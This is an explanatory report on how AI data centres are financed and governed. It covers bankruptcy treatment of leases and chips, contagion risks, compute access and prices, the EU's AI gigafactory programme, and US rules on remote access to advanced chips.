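For a building, lenders can ask a court to appoint a receiver, who manages the property and collects the rent until the lenders sell it. Quinn Emanuel expects data centre lenders to follow the example of a recent case over a $149 million mortgage, in which the lenders' trustee obtained a receiver and then moved towards foreclosure. The tenant can normally stay if it keeps paying rent. Clifford Chance recommends that the tenant and lender sign an agreement saying so, since a foreclosed building is worth far more with a tenant such as Meta or Oracle.

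### What US bankruptcy law does to leases

A bankruptcy filing generally stops creditors from seizing the bankrupt company's assets without the court's permission. A bankrupt company that rents a data centre can keep or reject the lease, and generally has up to 210 days to decide. It must keep meeting its obligations under the lease until it decides (Troutman Pepper Locke, *What Issues Exist for a Landlord When a Commercial Tenant Files*, 2025).

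If the tenant rejects the lease, the law limits the landlord's claim for future rent. The reference site PolicyRisk gives the rule, which in symbols is:

Cap = max(one year's rent, min(15% of remaining rent, three years' rent))

Anthropic's lease in Kentucky shows how severe this is. It should bring TeraWulf about $19 billion over 20 years. The table is based on assumed equal payments of $950 million a year.

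| Years left when Anthropic rejects the lease | Remaining rent | Landlord's maximum claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $19.0 billion | $2.85 billion |
| 10 | $9.5 billion | $1.43 billion |
| 5 | $4.75 billion | $0.95 billion |

TeraWulf could also claim overdue rent, but it might receive only part of either sum because it would share the remaining assets with other creditors. A deposit would not let it recover more than the cap. Courts usually subtract deposits from the capped claim and often treat letters of credit the same way, according to the Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2026).

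The cap can apply even if the tenant has enough money to pay in full. Jones Day's *Statutory Cap on Lease Rejection Damage Claims in Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a Missouri court approved a capped claim in the bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, even though shareholders might still receive something. A developer could in theory use bankruptcy to get out of expensive leases while its owners kept part of the business. Google's guarantee matters so much to Anthropic's landlords partly because the cap generally doesn't protect a guarantor that isn't bankrupt itself.

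The cap limits claims under leases of buildings and land, but not under cloud contracts or chip leases. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its landlords' claims would be reduced, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft could still claim their unpaid minimums, minus whatever they saved by not providing the capacity or earned by reselling it.

A bankrupt tenant can also sell its lease, often over the landlord's objection, if the buyer can show that it will pay. During a shortage, a long lease on a site with power could be worth a great deal. TeraWulf could end up with a tenant it didn't choose, quite possibly one of Anthropic's competitors.

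#### When the landlord fails

Tenants have more protection if the landlord goes bankrupt. If the landlord rejects the lease, the tenant can either leave the building or keep its rights under the lease, including possession and the right to sublet (Lowenthal, 2026, *Bankruptcy Court Decides Issue of First Impression Concerning Code Section 365(h)*). Meta could therefore probably stay at Hyperion even if the joint venture collapsed.

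Keeping its lease might not be enough to protect a tenant when the landlord goes bankrupt, because a data centre needs constant maintenance. If the landlord stops making repairs, the tenant can deduct its losses from the rent but can't claim anything more from the landlord's estate, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. If the cooling failed, the losses from idle chips could quickly exceed the rent. Meta runs its own campus and could arrange the repairs itself, but a tenant whose landlord also manages the site would be more exposed.

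These rights belong to tenants of real property, and a customer that buys cloud capacity doesn't lease the building. Even CoreWeave uses at least one of the sites behind DDTL 5.0 under a licence, which a court might not treat as a lease.

### What happens to the chips and the models

Lenders who can't find a new customer will try to sell the chips. American law requires the sale to be commercially reasonable, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel expects borrowers to challenge both the sale and the valuation. CoreWeave writes its chips off over six years, but lawyers and engineers who work on such projects generally expect chips to last three to four years, and some analysts expect only two or three. Rents for Nvidia's H100 fell 70 to 90 per cent between 2023 and March 2026 but recovered later that year, so a lender's loss depends heavily on when the default happens.

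Under DDTL 5.0, the money from a sale goes first to the agents' costs and lenders' fees, then to interest and principal. CoreWeave gets whatever remains, which would be nothing in a bad market.

Selling a chip lessor's property can also raise the question of whether the lessor owned the chips. A court may decide that a sale and leaseback was really a loan, in which case the chips belong to the bankrupt user and the investor has only a creditor's claim. SpaceX already reports its deal with Valor as a loan. A court would apply its own test, but Valor could not safely assume that it could simply collect the chips.

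A developer's models would probably keep running at first, since whoever controls the data centre would want the developer's payments. The lenders have a claim on the vehicle's assets, which don't include the developer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But owning the weights doesn't help the developer much if someone turns off the power or closes its account.

Developers can guard against losing a model's weights by keeping copies elsewhere. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about two terabytes, which can be copied over a 10-gigabit connection in roughly half an hour. But replacing thousands of chips could take months, and an interrupted training run would lose all progress since its last saved copy. Lenders selling the machines would also need to erase the weights, or let the developer do it, because the buyer might be a competitor.

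If the developer itself goes bankrupt, creditors can sell its weights, but licences complicate this. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised By Generative AI* (2026) warns that bankrupt companies may face difficult choices if they rely on non-exclusive licences, for example for data or software. Companies with licences to the developer's models can often keep using them even if the developer rejects the licence, so Microsoft could probably go on running OpenAI's models until 2032.

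### How one failure can spread

Several companies have enough roles in these deals that a single default could hurt them in more than one way.

| Company | Supplies | Guarantees | Owns part of | Buys capacity from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Chips and cloud capacity to Anthropic | Rent on Anthropic's data centres | Anthropic | SpaceX |
| Nvidia | Chips to CoreWeave and OpenAI's Ohio campus | OpenAI's leases in Ohio | CoreWeave | CoreWeave, if it can't sell it to others |
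| Microsoft | Cloud capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic | None reported | OpenAI and Anthropic | CoreWeave, Nebius and others |
| OpenAI | Models to Microsoft and Amazon | Nvidia's losses on the Ohio leases | CoreWeave | Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and others |

If Anthropic stopped paying, Google would lose money as guarantor, supplier and shareholder. Broadcom would have to cover losses on the chips, and SpaceX could lose a third of its revenue. All three would look for new customers at the same time, which would push rental prices down. CoreWeave's lenders would then suffer too, because the same prices determine what their collateral can earn.

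Loan agreements can spread a default more directly. Quinn Emanuel argues that a default on one CoreWeave loan could trigger defaults on all the others. The DDTL 5.0 agreement only partly supports this. Its ordinary cross-default clause covers debts of the vehicle, its subsidiaries and its immediate owner, but not those of CoreWeave's other vehicles. But a separate clause covers trouble at CoreWeave as guarantor, and the company's weakness could spread through that clause.

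Some investors also appear in several deals. Blue Owl manages money invested in Hyperion and in Oracle's sites, and public pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania have invested in one of Blue Owl's funds. Quinn Emanuel suggests that problems at one site could affect how Blue Owl treats another. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that officials at the Bank for International Settlements call such arrangements "shadow borrowing" and point out that banks also lend to the vehicles.

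### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thinks this makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another, and several weaknesses more likely to cause losses at once.

The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' debts and other commitments, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, slightly exceed $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) points out that this figure measures potential exposure, not losses companies have already recorded. Alphabet and Meta together had about $1.4 trillion of purchase commitments in September, roughly a third of the Bank's figure, for which they will receive chips, electricity and other goods. Such commitments become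 a problem if the companies no longer need what they ordered.

According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in a single week in November, with limited effect on other markets. The Bank of England also warned that a bigger fall could force investors to sell government bonds to cover their losses.

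Banks have lent the AI industry relatively little, which is a good reason to doubt that AI defaults would cause a banking crisis. According to Quinn Emanuel, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found in February 2026 that loans and other exposure to AI-related industries averaged 0.8 per cent of banks' assets. If banks lost half of that, they would lose 0.4 per cent of their assets, while their shareholders' equity is typically around 10 per cent of assets. The Bank of England judged that the British financial system had been resilient.

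The Chicago study also warned that banks probably have more exposure through loans to private credit funds and similar lenders. Up to a quarter of banks' loans to non-bank companies of this kind now go to private credit firms, compared with 1 per cent in 2013. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because the funds' investors would take losses before the banks did. A string of AI defaults would therefore probably hurt shareholders, private credit funds and insurers much more than bank depositors.

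If investors avoid AI, new data centres could still struggle to get funding, and some existing ones will need to refinance soon. The developers of three large sites that Oracle will rent for OpenAI borrowed $56 billion for only about four years and plan to replace the loans with longer-term debt. If investors are avoiding AI when the loans fall due, the developers could default even if Oracle is paying its rent on time.

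## Access to compute for developers, researchers and countries

Large customers reserve computing capacity years ahead, as Anthropic has with Google and Amazon. Smaller companies rent chips by the hour or on contracts of a few months to a year. Start-ups often begin with credits from a cloud company, and researchers can apply for time on publicly funded machines.

Compute owners usually give priority to long reservations because they borrow against those contracts. In 2026 this left little capacity for anyone who needed a few dozen chips at short notice.

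### Prices, waiting times and minimum contracts

Customers can rent chips by the hour on either on-demand or spot terms. An on-demand customer keeps the chips for as long as it pays. A spot customer pays less, but the provider can take the chips back within minutes, so the customer has to save its work often.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. Customers who committed for a year typically paid $1.45 to $1.95 an hour for an H100 in October 2025, and $2.10 to $2.70 by April 2026. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* gives midpoints of $1.70 in October and $2.35 in March, an increase of nearly 40 per cent.

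Newer chips also became more expensive to rent, though sources disagree on the price. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) reported in April that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rented for $4.08 an hour, up from $2.75 two months earlier. Digital Citizen, a consumer technology site, put the hourly price of one Blackwell model, the B200, at just under $5 in January and $5.50 to $5.80 later in the year. The two sources were probably measuring different kinds of rental.

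Many customers couldn't get chips at any of these prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that analysts asked providers in the spring for 64 H100s or H200s, a small cluster by industry standards, and half the providers had nothing left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

Providers also asked for longer commitments. According to Tunguz, CoreWeave raised its minimum contract from one year to three. Suppose a start-up needs 64 H100s for one month to train a model. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, the month would cost about $110,000, but a three-year contract would cost about $3.95 million. The start-up could rent out the time it doesn't need, and SemiAnalysis had heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters. But a small company may not want to manage sublets, and few lenders would finance such a contract.

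Since then, shorter contracts may have become slightly easier for customers to get. CoreWeave's lenders now finance such contracts, and Meta has promised to buy the capacity Nebius can't sell elsewhere, which helps Nebius pay for chips that smaller companies can rent.

Cloud credits help AI start-ups at the start. Google offers them up to $350,000 in credits, which would pay for 64 H100s for about 97 days at $2.35 per chip per hour, though cloud companies often charge more. Credits don't reserve any chips, and a start-up that builds its software around one company's services may find it expensive to leave when the credits run out.

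University researchers usually work with far fewer chips and accept that training takes longer. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) describes retraining Pythia-1B, a small language model, on four chips in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 chips for three days. This approach is practical for small models, but a frontier model would take centuries to train on four chips.

### How an owner could disadvantage a rival

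A cloud company that also develops AI can disadvantage a competitor that rents from it in several ways. The simplest is to supply its own teams first, as Microsoft did openly in early 2026. A competitor without a reservation then gets its chips later, even if the cloud company intends no harm.

Price can have a similar effect. Suppose a cloud company spends $2 an hour to provide a chip and rents it to a rival developer for $3. The rival uses each hour to produce answers that it sells for $3.50. If the cloud company sells equally good answers for $2.80, it still makes money, but the rival loses 20 cents an hour by matching the price. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. It works only if the rival can't rent more cheaply elsewhere, so it is a greater danger during a shortage.

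Tying means selling one product on condition that the customer also takes another. A cloud company could offer scarce chips only to customers that also buy its database or use its platform for selling models. It could also make the combination so much cheaper that few customers would choose anything else.

A cloud company can also tell from a developer's bills when the developer starts a large training run and how quickly use of its products is growing, without looking at the model. Anthropic warns its investors about this risk.

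The last method is to invest in a developer in return for exclusivity, as Microsoft did with OpenAI in 2019. The evidence for priority and exclusivity is strong, because the companies themselves have described both. The other methods are plausible, but there is much less public evidence that cloud companies have used them against AI developers.

### What competition authorities have found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It had legal power to demand the companies' documents, and its January 2025 staff report found that the cloud companies had received shares of their partners' revenue or profits, along with varying rights to be consulted, to control some decisions and to exclude competitors. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

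The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, and harder for the partners to change suppliers. They could also give cloud companies sensitive information that nobody else had. The report, which ended the study, did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Some of it is out of date because OpenAI can now buy compute and sell its products through any cloud.

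Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded an inquiry into the whole cloud market in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 per cent of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider each year. The CMA attributed the low switching rate to technical obstacles and the fees that providers charge for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft weakened competitors by charging more for some of its software when customers ran it on those competitors' clouds, a practice close to tying.

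The inquiry ordered no remedies. It recommended that the CMA consider in early 2026 whether to investigate Amazon and Microsoft under a newer law, which lets the CMA set rules for companies with "strategic market status". Such an investigation can take nine months, and the CMA can set the rules only afterwards.

The European Commission opened three investigations under the Digital Markets Act in November 2025. Two concern whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services are "gatekeepers" between businesses and their customers, even though neither meets the law's usual size thresholds. The Commission aimed to finish these in about a year. A gatekeeper has six months to comply, so a company designated in November 2026 would have until May 2027. The third concerns whether the law suits cloud services at all, and its report is also due around May 2027.

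Rules on data fees and software licences could help developers that want to switch cloud providers. They would do less for a start-up that can't find 64 chips, because the rules don't add capacity.

### Evidence that smaller developers still have options

The five hyperscalers own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, but they have often rented to their competitors. Google supplies Anthropic and Meta, and SpaceX rents chips to both Anthropic and Google. If these companies cared mainly about holding rivals back, they would have turned these deals down. The deals are much weaker evidence that they will rent to small customers, because a company may rent to a rival that pays $3 billion a month and ignore one that pays $100,000.

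Neoclouds also give developers more companies to rent compute from. However, Microsoft and Meta have reserved much of the neoclouds' capacity, which leaves less for smaller users.

Compute has become cheaper over the long run. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. The rise in rental prices in early 2026 was about as large, so it cancelled out roughly a year of progress for anyone who had to rent. If the shortage ends, the long-term trend should matter more.

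Efficient models with freely available weights are probably the best counterargument. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier experiments and staff. A start-up can download such a model and adapt it for far less than the cost of training one. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that models of this kind were not too far behind the best closed ones.

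A company that downloads an open-weight model still needs chips to run it. SemiAnalysis named strong demand for open-weight models as one cause of the 2026 shortage. These models let many more developers build good products, and those developers compete for the same rented chips.

### Which country controls the compute

A developer in Nairobi can rent chips in Ireland, so a country doesn't need its own data centres to have access to compute. But its government may worry that someone abroad could take that access away. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu ask where a data centre is located and which countries' companies run the cloud service and supply the chips. A country can be independent in only some of these respects.

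Only about thirty countries have public cloud services with AI chips on their territory. Many of these countries rely on American or Chinese cloud companies, and nearly all rely on American chip designers. The Narvik site in Norway has a typical mix of nationalities, with a British developer, an American cloud company as its tenant and American chips.

The kind of control over compute that matters most depends on what a government wants to do. It can inspect a data centre on its territory, enforce its data laws there or cut off the electricity. These powers are enough to shut the data centre down, but not to keep it running if the operator leaves.

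The cloud company's home country can act faster, through the company itself. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. India had not joined the sanctions. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. The suspended services were office software, but a cloud company could cut off AI compute in the same way.

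Control over chip supply takes effect more slowly than control over cloud services, because a ban on new chips leaves the old ones running. The nationality of the cloud company therefore matters most to a government worried about a sudden crisis, while the chip supplier matters more to one planning ten years ahead. Very few countries can do anything about their chip supply on their own.

### The European Union's AI gigafactories

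The EU is trying to reduce this dependence by paying for part of the capacity of large new data centres, which it calls AI gigafactories. It already supports 19 smaller "AI factories", most of them attached to public supercomputers. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* requires a gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the most powerful AI factory.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, invited bids on 30 July 2026 for up to seven sites, according to its *Tender Specifications* (2026). The chip figures below are minimums in H100-equivalents.

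| | Medium-sized site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Chips in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money in the first phase | €100 million per site | €200 million per site |
| Further EU money for expansion | up to €400 million per site | up to €800 million per site |

National governments must at least match the EU's contribution, which brings public funding to the €10 billion reported in headlines. Only €2 billion of that belongs to the first phase, half from the EU and half from its members. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

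#### Who owns a gigafactory

A group of companies builds, owns and runs each site, and covers its operating costs. The regulation let the EU either pay for part of the computing equipment, which it would then have owned for at least five years, or promise to buy machine time. The EU chose machine time, so it will own none of the chips under these contracts. It pays only once the site is working, so it will also lose little if the chips age quickly or the owner goes bankrupt.

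A national government can still buy shares in the company that owns a site. In Spain's bid, the state would hold 47.99 per cent and Catalonia 1 per cent, according to *719 millones para la gigafactoría* (2026) on the blog TIC's en la Web. Telefónica, the bank Santander and the construction company ACS would each hold 15.67 per cent, and Multiverse Computing, an AI company, 4 per cent, giving the private shareholders a narrow majority. Revista Ejecutivos' *Telefónica, ACS y Santander controlarán el 47 % de la gigafactoría* (2026) also puts the combined stake of the three largest private shareholders at 47 per cent.

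The Spanish government approved €719 million for the project. If it spends all of that on shares in the company, the company will start with about €1.5 billion. Lockwood puts the budget at €4 billion, so most of the rest would have to come from loans, later investment or customers who pay in advance.

The EU and the governments that fund a gigafactory also have vetoes that don't depend on owning shares. A public governance body must approve changes in who controls the site, moves of important equipment out of the EU, and access agreements with foreign customers that might threaten Europe's security or autonomy. This gives governments more say, at least over who may use the machines, than Blue Owl gets from its 80 per cent stake in Hyperion.

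#### How much machine time the money buys

Payments begin when a site is ready, at most 18 months after the contract, and continue for five years at agreed prices. A large site in its first phase would receive €200 million from the EU and another €200 million from national governments, or €80 million a year. The number of chips this would keep busy all year is:

Chips = yearly payment ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours)

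The prices here are assumptions.

| Price per H100-equivalent per hour | Chips the public money pays for | Share of a 40,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|
| €2 | 4,570 | 11% |
| €3 | 3,040 | 8% |
| €4 | 2,280 | 6% |

At the same prices, the first-phase payments for all seven sites would buy time on about 11,000 to 23,000 chips. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that the EU uses as its benchmark, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. So the public share of all seven gigafactories would at first be smaller than JUPITER alone. National governments could buy more than the minimum, and prices should fall as chips improve.

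The money also has to pay for platforms and services, not only chips. At the large sites, 60 per cent of the purchased time is for ready-made platforms on which developers can train and adapt models, and 40 per cent is for finished AI services, which suit small companies and public offices without AI specialists. Public bodies, EU-funded research projects and smaller companies working on their own innovations will get the EU's share free.

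A researcher who wants to train a very large model may still have to wait. The contract requires the owner to make its best efforts to provide a single large block of chips for such work, but doesn't guarantee one. EuroHPC can also use its computing time for an EU-wide competition among developers of open frontier models.

The EU may contribute less in total than the maximum. Its contribution to each site can't exceed 17 per cent of the site's spending on computing equipment, so a large site would need to spend €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion. EuroHPC estimates that a complete gigafactory, including buildings, will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. Sites near that estimate would receive considerably less than €1 billion.

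#### Seven public projects against one private campus

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| JUPITER | about 24,000 |
| One large gigafactory after expansion, minimum | 100,000 |
| All seven in the first phase, minimum | 220,000 |
| SpaceX's Colossus sites, end of 2025 | about 550,000 |
| All seven after expansion, minimum | 600,000 |
| OpenAI's Abilene campus, November 2026 | just over 1 million |

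If all seven sites reach only their minimum size, together they will have about 60 per cent of the compute that OpenAI already uses at Abilene. Their total would be 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and that stock is growing quickly. Some bidders plan to build much more than the minimum. AION, a French group led by the cloud company Scaleway, aims for 288,000 H100-equivalents, according to Lockwood.

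The gigafactories could still make a real difference in Europe, more than doubling the EU's AI compute according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). A developer with sole use of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents for three months, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 15 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. But the site's owner is unlikely to ask its other customers to wait that long.

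#### American customers in a European site

A company under European control must lead each bid, and European staff must run the core systems inside the EU. Bidders have to plan for European software within four years of opening. European chips are optional, and most of the chips will be American.

American cloud companies can also be the main customers of a gigafactory. They may run their part of it themselves, and the services they sell from it need not meet all the sovereignty conditions. The site must still screen their users. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the plan may therefore depend on the companies whose dominance it is meant to reduce. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already lease much of Europe's new data centre space, because their contracts let the centres' developers recover their investment faster.

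The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC to reject any bid in which a non-European cloud company has a dominant position. The rule on European control partly meets this request, but it doesn't stop an American customer from taking most of the capacity. EuroHPC has a practical reason to allow that, because public money pays for perhaps a tenth of the machine time at first, and an owner that can't sell the rest will fail. The bigger danger is that a hyperscaler signs for ten years and the site is full when European start-ups are ready to use it.

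#### Progress by December 2026

In October, EuroHPC moved the deadline for AI gigafactory bids to 3 December because it had received no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). That doesn't prove companies lacked interest, since they often submit large bids at the last moment. On 5 November, EuroHPC postponed the deadline for medium-sized sites again, to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that some national governments needed more time to commit their money. The December deadline for large sites did not change.

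Several groups had prepared bids by then. In November the Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for the Spanish site at Móra la Nova, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026). Lockwood puts the site's initial capacity at 54 megawatts, less than a twentieth of Abilene's. Nokia, Nscale, Telia, Skeleton and the Finnish cloud company Verda plan to connect sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). They had not yet chosen the Swedish site.

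If EuroHPC signs contracts in mid-2027 and the owners use all 18 months, the first phase will open around the end of 2028. Abilene had two working buildings about 18 months after construction started.

### American, British and Indian programmes

Researchers in the United States can apply for computing time through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that began in January 2024. It offers time on government supercomputers and capacity that Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies donate. The programme costs the government little, but researchers depend on donors who could sell that capacity instead.

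The British government buys its own supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. The government can give all of the computing time on these machines to research. In 2025 it promised to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. It also has to replace the chips when they become outdated, a job the EU leaves to the owners of its gigafactories.

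India subsidises the rental of chips from private providers. By late 2025 its programme offered more than 38,000 chips at an average of about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. That is well below American prices for H100s, though the Indian average includes slower chips. A subsidy helps researchers who can find chips but can't afford them. When providers have sold out, a subsidy adds capacity only if they trust the government to keep paying long enough to justify buying more chips.

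## What governments can require of compute owners

Governments pay for only a small share of the world's AI compute, but they can make rules for the companies that own the rest. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for regulating AI through compute. Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data and algorithms almost for free, but compute consists of expensive machines in a particular place.

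Sastry and colleagues describe four properties that make compute suitable for regulation. It is detectable, because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town. It is excludable, because suppliers can refuse to sell or rent chips to particular customers. Regulators can measure it by counting chips or the operations they perform. Very few companies produce it. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns.

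The main weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that developers keep learning to do more with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 10²⁵ two years later. The threshold would still cover the most advanced models, but it would gradually miss new models that have the abilities of older ones, including dangerous abilities. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also want regulators to leave small users alone, partly to protect their privacy.

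### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes making cloud companies responsible for part of this regulation, much as banks must check their customers for money laundering. A provider would verify who its large customers are, record how much compute they use, and report very large training runs. It would also protect its customers' models from theft and suspend a customer's account if a regulator ordered it to.

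A provider can do much of this without reading its customers' code, because a customer's bill sets an upper limit on the size of a training run:

Maximum operations = chips × peak speed × time

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A customer that rents 20,000 of them for 60 days therefore can't exceed about 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations at that precision. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a more realistic rate, the total would be about 4 × 10²⁵.

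The bill doesn't show whether the customer trained one large model, trained fifty small ones or answered users' questions. Network traffic gives a further clue, since a large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging results. A customer could disguise that pattern, but doing so would probably slow the training.

Developers that use several suppliers, as Anthropic does, are harder to track. If a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations at one supplier and another 5 × 10²⁵ at a second, the total would exceed 10²⁶, but neither supplier would see a run that large. A regulator would have to combine their records or get the total from the developer.

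### Who can see or stop a training run

The proposal works best when a cloud company owns the chips, runs them and rents them to someone else. Many of the arrangements in earlier sections divide these roles differently.

| Company | What it can usually see | How it can stop a run |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Power use, heat and deliveries of equipment | Cut the power or cooling, usually in breach of the lease unless a law requires it |
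| Chip owner that only leases out the chips | Where the chips are and whether the rent arrives | Repossess them after a default, which can take months |
| Operator | The customer's identity, its chips and hours, and some network traffic | Suspend the account within minutes |
| Tenant | The model, the data and the purpose | Stop the job at once |

The operator is the most useful company to regulate because it knows a good deal about how the chips are used and can act quickly. A landlord such as TeraWulf could confirm that a site is drawing 300 megawatts but would have trouble telling training from inference. Passive chip owners and lenders could help a regulator check whether an operator has declared all its machines. CoreWeave's lenders, for example, already require each chip to sit at an approved site, so their records could be compared with the operator's declaration.

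A bigger problem is that many frontier developers use machines that no independent company operates. Google runs the machines that DeepMind uses, and Meta will run Hyperion itself. On Epoch AI's estimates, DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI used 52 per cent of the compute of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025, mostly on their own companies' machines. A rule requiring cloud providers to report their customers would have missed roughly half of the five developers' compute. Anthropic's plan to lease chips and run more of them itself would increase the share missed.

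Regulators therefore also need to place duties directly on developers. They would need a way to check what an integrated company reports about itself, such as inspections, power records or protection for employees who report violations.

### The American rule on remote access

The most important rule on rented compute now in force is a US rule concerning Chinese companies. Until November 2026, US export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to these companies but generally let them rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

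The new Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The government issued the rule without first consulting the public, using powers under a 2018 export control law (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

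#### Who needs a licence

The rule restricts remote access indirectly, through licences for chips, although some summaries, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describe it as treating remote access itself as an export. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives certain customers "significant" computing power. These customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through its subsidiary in Singapore.

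In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely, and a company can't escape it by deliberately avoiding the facts.

The rule also adds a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they meet monthly reporting requirements, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The table applies the main provisions to some hypothetical cases.

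| Case | Does the rule require a licence? |
|---|---|
| A supplier ships chips to a Malaysian neocloud with no Chinese customers | Yes |
| An American cloud company installs chips in Malaysia for non-Chinese customers | No, subject to monthly reports |
| A Japanese data centre orders chips to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
| The same data centre rents them only for a Chinese shop's product recommendations | No |
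| A data centre was already renting 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer before 19 November | Yes, by 17 February 2027 |
| A data centre in Texas rents chips to a Chinese developer | No, because nobody exports the chips |

One large gap in the rules is that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). American authorities could monitor such a site more easily than one in Malaysia, but the Chinese company would get the compute either way.

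#### What counts as significant

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. For each chip, this is:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits per operation

An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. A few racks of Nvidia's newest chips would exceed it.

A cluster of 758 H100s is tiny compared with Abilene's million H100-equivalents, but it is still enough for serious work. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips with the same arithmetic speed as H100s, so it would take about five months on a cluster of that size. The threshold therefore leaves room for research and small services but makes it slow to train a competitive model.

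An operator can't stay below the limit by splitting the chips between two connected buildings. The limit applies to "linked data centres", which share work and data as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company might still be able to rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. These chips would be of little use for one large training run but could easily run models that answer users' questions.

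#### What operators must check

Data centres and chip exporters have to investigate who their customers are and who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. They have to keep monitoring after the chips arrive, because an owner or operator may need a licence if it later starts supplying significant compute to a Chinese company. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to a company that had no part in the original purchase.

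The exemption for recommendation systems, which choose products or videos for users, requires a different kind of check. The same chips could recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night. An operator that knows only its customer's name and bill couldn't tell which they were doing, so it would have to monitor the work more closely or rely on the customer's promise.

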